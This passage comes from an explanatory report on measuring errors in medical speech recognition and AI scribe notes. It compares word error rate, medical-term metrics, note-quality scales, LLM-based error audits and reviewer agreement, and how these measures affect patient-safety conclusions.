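To calculate it, someone first writes a reference transcript, an accurate record of every word spoken. A program lines this up with the recogniser's transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections. It then counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference transcript (N):

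Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a doctor says, "So um he has no chest pain and takes forty milligrams of furosemide." That is 13 words. Furosemide is the generic name for Lasix.

| What the recogniser writes | Errors | Word error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| he has no chest pain and takes forty milligrams furosemide | 3 deletions | 3/13 = 23.1% | None |
| so um he has chest pain and takes forty milligrams of furosemide | 1 deletion | 1/13 = 7.7% | Records a symptom the patient denied |
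| so um he has no chest pain and takes four hundred milligrams of furosemide | 1 substitution, 1 insertion | 2/13 = 15.4% | Multiplies the dose by ten |

The harmless transcript gets the worst score. The scores also depend on how the scoring tool prepares the text. Behling's tool first converts number words to digits, so the third transcript has "400" in place of "40". This counts as one substitution, and the error rate falls to 7.7%. The tool does not convert units, so writing "mg" for "milligrams" raises the error rate as much as the tenfold dose error does.

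A claim of 95% accuracy normally means a word error rate of 5%, or about 75 errors in a ten-minute consultation.

The word error rate is still easy to compute and repeatable, and a sudden jump can reveal a broken microphone. But a small change in it can accompany a large change in safety. When Jiang and colleagues added mild office, cafeteria and traffic noise to their simulated consultations, the word error rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.3%, while the share of unsafe outputs doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. A language model graded each output from 1 to 5 against a list of physician-checked facts. Grades of 1 or 2, given for errors such as a wrong number or a missing warning sign, counted as unsafe. The exact percentages depend on the model's grading, though it used the same rubric with and without noise.

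### Testing the word error rate against clinicians' judgement

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested whether the word error rate tracks clinical impact. They used 298 things that patients said in 42 conversations. Half of the conversations were real calls in which Dora, an AI telephone agent, followed up with patients after cataract surgery. The other half were mock primary-care consultations from PriMock57, a public collection. Google's recogniser transcribed the calls, and Deepgram's transcribed the consultations.

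Two clinicians separately compared each transcript with what the patient had said, using a few earlier lines for context. They judged whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and graded the change on a three-point scale.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change in understanding | "Well it's not painful, just a bit gritty" loses "well it's" |
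| 1 | A change with minimal clinical impact | An occasional smoker also appears to vape |
| 2 | A change with significant clinical impact | "Not painful, just a bit gritty" becomes "painful" |

The clinicians gave the same grade 79% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, especially as most of the errors were harmless, so researchers also report kappa, which removes it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

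Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.54, which is usually described as moderate agreement. Most disagreements were between grades 0 and 1. The clinicians then met and agreed on a single grade for each utterance.

Ellis and colleagues compared those grades with 28 automated metrics, after removing filler words and the 20 utterances that then contained no error. The word error rate had a rank correlation with clinical impact (Kendall's tau) of 0.21, where 0 means no relationship. The strongest metric, from a model that tests whether two sentences imply each other, reached 0.42. Even a perfect metric would probably score below 1 because so many utterances share a grade, but 0.21 is still weak. The word error rate was somewhat informative, averaging about 15 percentage points higher for significant errors than for harmless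 ones.

Two of the study's examples show how word error rate can mislead. A patient with shallow breathing was asked about swollen lips and a closing throat, and answered "Not throat", but could feel something in the lips. The transcript had "not so", which no longer rules out throat swelling, a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. Its word error rate was 11.8%. Another patient, asked about nausea, said they had "been feeling fine actually", which was transcribed as "it's sitting fine actually". The clinicians considered that error harmless, but the transcript's word error rate was 33.3%. All 28 metrics rated the harmless transcript as worse.

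Ellis and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade the errors. They used 248 of the utterances to refine its instructions automatically, with a heavy penalty for calling a significant error harmless, and kept 50 for the test. The model matched the agreed grade in 90% of test cases (95% confidence interval 82% to 96%). One clinician's original grades matched the agreed ones 94% of the time, and the other's matched 80% of the time.

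I don't think this proves that the model grades as well as a doctor. The two clinicians had set the agreed grades themselves, and the model had learned from their decisions. A different pair might have agreed on different grades. Fifty cases also include few significant errors, the kind a hospital most needs a judge to find.

The sample limits the other findings too. Ellis and colleagues left out every perfectly transcribed utterance and added badly transcribed ones from the mock consultations, so the average word error rate was 51%. The study therefore can't show how often dangerous errors occur in ordinary use, and the correlation might differ among better transcripts. The utterances averaged 11 words, so one wrong word changed an utterance's error rate by about nine percentage points. Over hours of speech, the word error rate could be a better guide to which of two recognisers is safer,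 but the study did not test that.

Both clinicians were ophthalmologists, although 175 of the 298 utterances came from primary care. They graded only patients' speech, whereas new doses and follow-up plans mostly come from the doctor. Six of the ten authors worked at Ufonia, which makes Dora and would benefit from a cheap automated way to show that its transcripts are safe. The company has released the grades for the mock consultations, so others can check them, but it has not released the data from its own calls.

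A metric that doesn't account for meaning can rank errors in the wrong order, and this central finding doesn't depend much on any of the points above. The furosemide sentence is one example, and Ellis and colleagues found the same problem in real transcripts.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, cite research showing that AI judges' scores also change with the wording of the instructions and between repeated runs. They used a large model's judgements to train a small one that always gives the same transcript the same score. The small model distinguishes between errors that change only the wording, errors that change how a listener understands the speaker, and errors that change the outcome. However, it can learn the large model's mistakes, and it is designed for speech in general rather than for medicine.

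### Counting only medical terms

A simpler alternative is to count errors only on medical terms. The survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) describes a version that treats each medical concept as a single word. Behling's tool works the same way, so writing "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" counts as one full error, with no credit for getting "insulin" right.

Medical terms made up only 2.7% of the words in the PriMock57 consultations, so errors on them barely affect the overall word error rate. On the doctors' side of those consultations, a model trained on medical dictation had an overall rate of 42.8%, against 19.1% for a small version of Whisper. On medical terms, their error rates were 24.5% and 23.4%, too close to say which was better. A buyer who looked only at the overall rate would have rejected the dictation model for its errors on everyday speech.

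The result depends on the list of terms. Behling, who works for a software company, built one with 19,373 entries from public sources. After he removed truncated and abbreviated names, it contained 79% of the generic drug names in a Canadian province's benefit file. It has no separate vocabulary for laboratory tests or bacteria. A hospital could add its own formulary, but should finalise the list before testing, as *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026) did with 66 terms for Hausa, a West African language. Behling's tool counts terms that the recogniser invents. The Hausa study counted only spoken terms that the recogniser missed, so an invented drug name would not have affected the score.

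This metric can also miss the most dangerous errors. In the furosemide sentence, the list would probably match "chest pain" and "furosemide". If the transcript drops "no", both terms are still correct, so the medical-term error rate is 0%. It is also 0% when 40 mg becomes 400 mg, because Behling's list excludes bare numbers. A hospital that uses this metric should separately count errors in negation, doses, units and sides of the body.

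### Grading errors in the finished note

For an ambient scribe, reviewers also need to compare the note with the recording or a reference transcript, list the errors and grade each one by severity.

It is clearer to report each severity separately, along with the share of notes that contain at least one clinically significant error, than to combine the grades into a weighted score. The ranking of products under a weighted score can depend on the weights, and nothing in the notes determines which weights are right. Suppose 100 notes from product A contain 40 minor errors and 5 serious ones, while 100 from product B contain 90 minor errors and 1 serious one. If a serious error counts as 5 minor ones, A has the better (lower) score, 65 to 95. If it counts as 20, B does, 110 to 140.

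Measuring the share of notes with an error also avoids double counting. Fox and colleagues searched each note several times for different kinds of error and had 618 verified findings. When they grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, roughly 265 distinct errors remained, but the share of notes with an error did not change.

Severity grades need a written rubric. When a physician on Fox's team graded 20 omitted facts without seeing the existing grades, 70% of the new grades matched exactly and none was more than one grade away. This agreement is good enough to separate trivial errors from grave ones, but borderline grades will still depend on the reviewer. Instructing reviewers to apply a stricter or more lenient standard can also change the error count several-fold.

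### Why note-quality scales are a poor measure of safety

Many evaluations of scribes use a note-quality scale instead of counting errors. The most common is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), from 2012. Reviewers score a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent.

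Only two of those items, accuracy and thoroughness, directly concern wrong or missing information. If an otherwise excellent note listed 80 units of insulin instead of 8, a reviewer who noticed might give it 2 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, a total of 42 out of 45. In the Gold Coast trial, which used a shortened version on 18 pairs of notes, the scribe's notes scored slightly lower than the clinicians' for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5) but higher overall (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40), because better organisation and thoroughness outweighed the difference in accuracy.

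In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict. The study came from Suki, a company that sells an AI scribe. Reviewers compared AI notes with notes that physicians had written from the same 97 recordings. They reported invented content in 31% of their reviews of AI notes and 20% of their reviews of physicians' notes, yet they preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's note 39% of the time. Average quality scores were almost identical, at 4.20 out of 5 for AI notes and 4.25 for physicians' notes.

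Reviewers also often disagree about the scores. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which pairs of raters scored 220 emergency department notes, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.07. Those raters had no training in the scale, which may explain part of the result. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, doctors used eight of the scale's items to rate AI summaries of calls about heart attack patients. Pairs of ratings matched exactly 62% of the time, but the average kappa was 0.19. In *The broken ruler* (2026), Suki reports that when two trained physicians scored the same note, they agreed no more often than chance, and did not agree at all on invented or incorrect facts. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows* reports that Suki is exploring a replacement scale, which gives the company a commercial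 interest in this finding.

There is evidence on the other side. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes the PDQI-9 as reliable for notes that clinicians write. Palm and colleagues also reported high agreement in most specialties, but they used a different statistic, called rWG. It compares the spread between reviewers with the spread that random scores would produce:

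rWG = 1 − (variance between reviewers / variance of random scores)

On a five-point scale, random scores have a variance of 2. If one reviewer gives a note 4 and the other gives it 5, the variance is 0.5 and rWG is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, which Palm and colleagues count as high. Two reviewers could therefore differ by one point on every note and still appear to agree well. When nearly all scores are 4 or 5, a high rWG shows that reviewers use the same end of the scale, but not that they can tell a safe note from a dangerous one.

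Scores from different studies are also hard to compare because researchers keep changing the scale. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* dropped two items, one of them because "useful" was too ambiguous. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* dropped one item and redefined another. A comparison of 11 scribes that UW Medicine describes used ten items. A hospital can still use the scale to check whether notes are readable and well organised, but it should not treat a good score as evidence of safety.

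### Building a hospital's own test set

A hospital can avoid many of these problems by building a test set from its own recordings and running it through every product it is considering. The set needs two parts. The first is a random sample of consultations, recorded with consent in the rooms and with the microphones that staff will use. It should cover each specialty and include telephone calls, interpreters and patients with a range of accents. Staff should not remove dull or inaudible recordings, because the sample has to represent ordinary work.

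The other part should be deliberately difficult. Staff and actors can record scenes based on the hazard log, with similar drug names, a quiet "no", a change of dose, a long silence or a treatment that the doctor proposes and then retracts. Playing the same scenes with and without background noise, as Jiang and colleagues did, shows how much of the error comes from the noise. The hospital should report results for this part separately, because its error rate won't represent ordinary use.

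Scripts should supplement real recordings rather than replace them, because invented dialogue may be tidier than the way people talk. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios with planted traps, and 18% of the resulting notes contained a verified failure. The figure was 43% for the PriMock57 consultations, in which clinicians talked to actors.

The hospital must be able to keep the audio. In *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, reviewers could not score accuracy because the system had kept neither a recording nor a transcript. The hospital should also withhold the test recordings from suppliers until the test, so that nobody can tune a product to them.

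A professional transcriptionist should write the reference transcript from the audio, including filler words, false starts and speaker names, and mark inaudible passages instead of guessing. A clinician from the specialty should then listen to the passages that mention drugs, doses, sides of the body or negations. Correcting a software draft is quicker, and Ellis and colleagues did this for the cataract calls, but people tend to accept plausible mistakes. Any draft should at least come from software that isn't being tested. Everyone needs the same rules for writing numbers and units, or the difference between "40 mg" and "forty milligrams" will be counted as an error.

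Before seeing any drafts from an ambient scribe, the clinician should also list the facts a safe note must contain, so that reviewers can check for omissions. Jiang and colleagues had a language model draft such lists from the human transcripts, and physicians then corrected them and added missing facts.

Two clinicians who know the specialty should grade the errors independently, without knowing which product made them. The three grades that Ellis and colleagues used are a good starting point, with grade 2 reserved for clinically significant errors. The clinicians should practise on recordings outside the test set, compare their reasons for each grade and add difficult cases to the rubric as examples. Including some correct passages helps to identify a clinician who marks everything as an error.

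After both reviewers have graded the whole set, the hospital should save their grades and calculate agreement before the reviewers discuss them. They can then use the recording to go through the grades they disagree on. If they still differ, a third clinician should decide without knowing who gave which grade, so that the reviewers' seniority does not influence the decision.

When significant errors are rare, overall agreement between reviewers can look excellent even if they often disagree about which errors are significant. Suppose two reviewers grade 100 errors. Both call the same 4 significant, each calls 3 others significant that the other does not, and they agree that the remaining 90 are minor. They agree on 94% of the errors, but on only 4 of the 10 that either of them called significant. With agreement this low on significant errors, the hospital should rewrite its definition of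 a significant error and have the reviewers grade the set again before it compares any products.

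## How often errors occur in dictated, AI-drafted and human-written notes

Published error rates for clinical notes range from 0.3% to 97%. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers count errors. Some report the percentage of words that are wrong, while others report the percentage of notes with at least one error. Studies also differ in whether they check drafts or signed notes, and in how strictly reviewers judge errors.

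### Dictation

The most detailed figures for dictation are now mostly of historical interest. They come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two health systems, in Boston and Colorado. Speech recognition software produced the first version of each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with their own transcript of the recording.

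| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's text | 7.4 | 209 of 217 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 129 of 217 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the physician signed | 0.3 | 92 of 217 | 17 (7.8%) |

Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who cut clinically significant errors from 468 to 41. After the physicians' review, 21 remained. One signed note still had "grown mass" where the doctor had said "groin mass". When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a marked blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still had these blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

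Zhou and colleagues counted an error as clinically significant if it could affect billing or a lawsuit, so some of these errors posed no danger to patients. The count also probably missed some errors. When two people independently checked the same 33 notes, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, although most of the missed errors were minor.

The number of errors per 100 words did not depend on a note's length, so longer notes tended to contain more errors. Discharge summaries were the longest and had the most errors per word. About nine in ten had a clinically significant error before correction, compared with about half of the office notes. Any percentage of notes with an error therefore depends partly on their length.

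Zhou says in *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, the project's final report, that most dictation at both health systems now goes straight into the record and clinicians correct it themselves. The 7.8% figure therefore reflects a transcriptionist's review, which these hospitals have largely given up. Clinicians who work without a transcriptionist start from the recogniser's text, and nearly two-thirds of those unedited notes had a clinically significant error.

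A 2017 study by Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera compared speech recognition with a keyboard and mouse among 35 emergency clinicians in Australia. Zhou and colleagues report that documentation took 18% longer with speech recognition and contained 4.3 times as many errors. They also cite a study of breast imaging reports, in which 23% of the reports made with speech recognition had a major error, compared with 4% of those transcribed by people. In their own earlier work, typed notes had 0.45 errors per 100 words, about the same as dictated notes after a transcriptionist had corrected them.

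Newer results for dictation are scarce. *Evaluation and comparison of errors on nursing notes* (Peivandi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2022) compared spelling errors in notes produced by two speech recognisers and by handwriting, but spelling errors are a poor guide to harm. Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2016, so 7.4 errors per 100 words is probably too high for a current product in a quiet office. A hospital would have to measure the current rate itself.

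### Ambient scribes in simulated consultations

Biro and colleagues tested two AI scribes using scripts edited from transcripts of 11 real outpatient visits, in specialties from cardiology to urgent care. Two medical residents each read every script aloud once with each scribe running, while a researcher played the patient. The residents then checked the 44 resulting draft notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them (70%), an average of about three per note across all 44.

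The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61. Omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's, while irrelevant or misplaced text made up 6% and 25%. The first product's errors are harder to spot on the screen, but a hospital that compared only the totals would have judged the products about equal.

Several features of the test affect the 70% figure. The residents had just read the script aloud, so they were better able to notice an omission than a clinician would be at the end of a busy clinic. Biro and colleagues did not grade severity, so the figure includes trivial errors. The edited scripts were tidier than real conversation and so probably easier for the scribes to process.

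AI drafting can cause many errors even when no speech recognition is involved. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had professionals transcribe 14 simulated visits, then gave the transcripts to ChatGPT-4 with a one-line instruction to write a note. The notes averaged 23.6 errors per visit, 86% of them omissions. That is eight times as many as Biro and colleagues found per note, probably in large part because of how the team counted errors. Two clinical experts had listed in advance everything a note should report, and each missing item counted as an error.

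Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated visits to five commercial AI scribes in 2025. They found an average of 3.0 errors per visit that could cause moderate to severe harm, according to Federal Practitioner, a news outlet for US government clinicians. This figure is more useful to a hospital than a total that includes trivial omissions.

### Eleven scribes against clinicians

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, compared AI scribes with clinicians. For the study, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary-care visits with actors as patients, covering back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a pharmacy consultation and a nurse's follow-up of heart failure. Eleven AI scribes and a pool of 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurses wrote notes from the recordings, as described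 in the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. Each visit had three human notes, and six raters scored each note, according to NEJM Clinician.

The raters used a ten-item version of the PDQI-9 quality scale, with a maximum of 50 points. The human notes scored higher for every visit and on all ten items. The gap was widest for the back pain visit (43.8 against 20.3).

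Poor audio probably explains much of the widest gap. Melillo (2026), who covered Reddy's conference talk, writes that the visit with the widest gap had heavy background noise and that both patient and physician wore masks. Federal Practitioner mentions one noisy visit and one masked visit but doesn't say whether they were the same visit. Either way, the study had too few noisy or masked recordings to separate the effect of the audio from that of the clinical problem.

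The comparison was fair in two important respects, because everyone worked from the same recordings and the raters were blinded. But the clinicians had no patients waiting, so their notes may be better than those they write in a normal clinic. The AI scribes' notes were unedited drafts, which a clinician would normally correct before signing. The quality scores also do not give an error rate. Supplier contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for individual products.

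Other researchers have reported much better scores for scribes. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* cites a study by Tierney and colleagues in which AI notes scored 48 out of 50 on a modified PDQI-9. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) rated notes from all six scribes they tested in Canada good to excellent, though the notes still had omissions. In the Gold Coast trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the scribe's notes scored slightly higher than clinicians' notes.

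The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) describes a study by Morey and colleagues that compared AI notes with those of professional human scribes across 710 emergency department visits. The AI notes scored about the same as the scribes' notes for adults but lower for children. Physicians also wrote more of the text themselves when they used the AI scribe, which may account for some of the AI notes' apparent quality.

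### An audit of 565 notes

Fox and colleagues published the most detailed account so far of the errors in scribes' notes. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribe products and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. Fifty-seven of the consultations came from the PriMock57 collection, 45 were simulated US visits from another public collection, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received a written transcript and produced two notes per consultation, so half of the notes in the audit were produced without speech recognition.

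The AI model Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, looking for one particular kind of error in each of 11 passes and for any other errors in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then separately tried to refute each of those 5,898, using the full note and transcript. A candidate counted as a verified finding if both models kept it, or if they disagreed and a third model upheld it. This left 618 verified findings, about one in ten of the candidates checked.

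Verified errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate was 21% for Scribe A, 40% for Scribe B and 42% for Scribe C. Scribe A may have done better partly because it did not have to recognise speech. Fox and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the products.

The table shows the five largest groups of errors, with the approximate number of distinct errors behind the findings.

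| Group | Findings | Distinct errors | Scribes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | A, B, C | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets per dose became one |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | A, B, C | A patient with an inaudible name became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | A | The note gave the advice but not the diagnosis behind it |
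| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | B, C | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
| History written up as an examination | 42 | 13 | B, C | Notes of telephone calls listed examination findings |

In the medicines group, Scribe C replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. This looks like the same kind of mistake as writing clonazepam for clobazam. Scribe C also recorded nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps.

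None of the products had access to a patient record. A scribe connected to the record would usually have the patient's name and sex, and could justifiably convert "yesterday" to a date. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8% (20.8% to 29.0%). That figure would apply to a connected scribe only if access to the record prevented every error of these two kinds and had no other effect.

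Two clinicians checked small samples of the findings. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. The samples also contained 13 candidates that the models had rejected, mixed in without labels, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. This suggests that the models were stricter than a clinician would be. It could also mean that clinicians tend to agree with any possible error they are shown, since they rejected only one of the 46 items.

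The audit probably missed some errors. Claude Opus 5 discarded 7,780 candidate errors as unimportant, and nobody audited them. Nobody measured how many errors all 12 passes missed, or how much the result would change if the models ran again. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the two checkers for candidates it had proposed itself.

The 31.3% rate may not apply to hospitals, because the consultations involved no real patients and were all in English and from primary care or outpatient clinics. The rate also depends on the mix of recordings. It was 28% for the simulated US visits but 13.5% for a few scenarios whose author did not know what errors the team was trying to provoke. Fox and colleagues didn't name the products or publish the notes, so outsiders can't check the figures for each product. They work for a company that sells evaluation tools, although they used none of its products in the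 audit and released their method for free.

### How the reviewer's instructions change the error rate

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the instructions they gave the checking models. They had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again under a different instruction. The original told it to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to do so. The new one told it to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

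| Who judged the candidates | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Accept if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The wording alone raised the share of accepted candidates by about 70 percentage points. GPT-5.5 also flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same instruction. Adding a second model and a tiebreak barely changed the total. The 28% figure is roughly the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute, and 97% is the share in which a careful reader would want to change something, so neither is the true error rate.

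The strict instruction also favoured some kinds of error over others. In the full audit, the models accepted 32% of candidate errors involving a wrong dose or measurement, but only 6% of candidate omissions. Anyone can check a dose against the transcript, but deciding whether an omission matters takes judgement, so the models could usually give a reason for rejecting one. Another model pass re-read 40 rejected omissions and attributed 10 of the rejections to the missing fact appearing elsewhere in the note, where a clinician who looked only in the expected section would have missed it.

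Omissions therefore made up only 23% of the verified findings, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors counted by Biro, Anderson, Kernberg and their colleagues. The lower share does not necessarily mean that the scribes left out less. According to Fox and colleagues, omissions would have been the largest class if the models had accepted them as readily as invented content.

Suppliers have seen the same effect in their own products. Fox and colleagues cite one company whose measured share of notes with unsupported content fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when it counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Another found errors in 24.4% of its AI notes using an automated reviewer, and in 6.2% when clinicians checked without one. In each case, the supplier could accurately quote the lower figure.

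The unit of counting can change a figure just as much. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues also cite, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. If a note has 20 sentences and each has that chance of containing an invention, independently of the others, then:

Share of notes with an invention = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 26%

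Invented statements tend to cluster in certain notes, so the true share of notes containing one is probably lower. Even so, a product with invented statements in 1.5% of its sentences could perform almost the same as one with them in a quarter of its notes.

Groups that use the same unit can get similar results. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, 15.4% of notes had at least one verified omission. In a pilot in which 31 physicians reviewed their own AI drafts, the figure was 18%. The methods differed so much that the agreement may be a coincidence.

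A hospital that receives an error rate from a supplier should ask for the reviewers' instructions, the definition of an error, the unit of counting and examples of what the reviewers rejected. Without these, it can't compare the rate with another supplier's.

### Errors in notes that people write

An AI scribe that makes many errors could still be an improvement, because notes written by people are often wrong or incomplete. For *Lost in transcription* (2025), Treloar, Ting and colleagues filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and compared what the team said with what the intern wrote. Clinicians picked out 1,230 points that would probably affect the patient's progress or delay discharge if nobody recorded them. The notes left out 28.3% of these points and recorded another 4.1% wrongly.

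Some of the interns' errors were as serious as those scribes make. One intern wrote that a drain should stay in after the surgeon had said it should come out, and a patient who complained of nausea was recorded as denying it. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 89% among interns, and those with more experience were no more accurate. Everyone knew about the camera, which might have made the interns more careful than usual.

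Doctors also record things that did not happen. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient visits. The physicians believed the study was about how they spent their time. Recordings of the visits confirmed 38.5% of the notes' entries saying that the physician had asked about symptoms in a part of the body, such as the heart or the skin. The observers confirmed 53.2% of the physical examinations recorded in the notes.

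The first of these figures is low partly because more than half of the notes contained a stock phrase saying all other symptoms were absent. Berdahl and colleagues took this to mean the physician had asked about all 14 parts of the body on their list. Without the phrase, the figure rises to 54.2%. Electronic records make such text easy to insert, and US rules tied payment to how much a doctor documented.

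The physicians were much more accurate about examinations relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary problems, 5% of the recorded examinations of that area were unsupported, compared with 82% of the recorded ear, nose and throat examinations. A scribe's errors may not follow this pattern. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the examination invented for a telephone consultation about a rash was of the rash itself.

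Outpatient notes have similar problems. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* describes an earlier study in which actors posing as patients visited 36 physicians and secretly recorded the visits. Across 105 visits, the notes omitted or incompletely covered 455 findings (about four per visit) and falsely recorded 181 (about two per visit). For the paper's own study, researchers recorded 49 visits with real patients at US veterans' clinics. Most of the notes left out at least one aspect of the visit, and only 32 included a medication list.

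Patients notice some of these errors. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed patients who could read their notes online. One in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of those who reported one considered it serious. In a smaller survey, *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 17.8% of 445 patients had noticed errors in their records. Both figures depend on who answered, and only about a fifth of the patients Bell and colleagues contacted responded. Patients can also be wrong about what counts as a mistake, or miss a wrong dose that looks normal to them.

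### Which comparisons are fair

The two studies can't show whether scribes or interns leave out more, because they measured omissions differently. The audit by Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of the scribes' notes, while Treloar and colleagues found that interns left out 28.3% of the important points. The ward rounds had about nine important points each, of which the interns omitted an average of 2.6, so counting by note would make the interns look far worse. The studies also used different standards. Treloar and colleagues counted every missing point that clinicians considered important, while the AI models rejected most of the omissions they checked.

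Dictation can look much safer than an AI scribe when corrected notes are compared with uncorrected drafts. Zhou and colleagues found clinically significant errors in 7.8% of signed dictated notes, while Fox and colleagues found verified errors in 31.3% of scribes' drafts. A transcriptionist and a physician had already reviewed and corrected the dictated notes, but nobody had corrected the drafts. In the speech recogniser's raw text, 63.6% of notes had clinically significant errors, which makes dictation look worse than the scribes. That comparison isn't fair either, because the two teams defined errors differently and the recogniser dates from 2016.

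Comparisons within a single study are usually safer. Zhou and colleagues applied the same definitions to all three versions of each note, so the drop from 63.6% to 7.8% is good evidence that correction helped, even if another team would have counted more or fewer errors. Palm and colleagues had the same reviewers assess AI notes and physicians' notes on the same visits. The gap in invented content, 31% for the AI notes against 20% for the physicians' notes, is more useful to a hospital than either figure alone, because a different standard might have raised or lowered both. The result was also unfavourable to Suki's own product.

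The physicians in that study wrote their notes from recordings, as the clinicians in the veterans' study did. Such comparisons test a scribe's draft against what a clinician can write when concentrating on one recording, not against the notes that clinicians write between patients or at home in the evening. The Gold Coast trial was closer to normal practice because it used notes that clinicians had written for the same appointments, but it was small and scored quality instead of counting errors.

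The fairest comparison for a rollout decision is between signed notes written with a scribe and signed notes written in the usual way, in the same clinics and under the same review. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that no current research covered the notes clinicians had edited for the record. A hospital can measure its own baseline by recording some consultations, with consent, in which clinicians write their notes as usual. Reviewers should then assess both sets of notes together, unlabelled and in random order. They may still recognise a scribe's style, so the hospital should ask them to guess each note's source and check whether they guess better than chance.

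## Whether clinicians catch errors when they review a draft

The usual reassurance about ambient scribes, as Fox and colleagues put it, is that a clinician signs every note. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that this only works if clinicians read drafts closely and are good at spotting errors in them. Published studies of scribes have mostly measured time and workload, so they don't show that clinicians do either. The nearest evidence comes from studies of similar tasks, such as reviewing AI-written summaries, patient messages and radiology reports, in which reviewers missed between about a fifth and two-thirds of the errors on average.

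### How many errors remain after review

The catch rate is the share of errors in draft notes that the reviewing clinician corrects before signing. The residual error rate is the share of signed notes that still contain a clinically significant error. If every affected draft contains exactly one such error, the two are related like this:

Residual error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

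Suppose 10% of drafts contain a clinically significant error. If clinicians catch 90% of these errors, 1% of signed notes still have one, or 10 notes a day at a hospital that signs 1,000 a day. If they catch 60%, 4% of signed notes still have one, or 40 a day.

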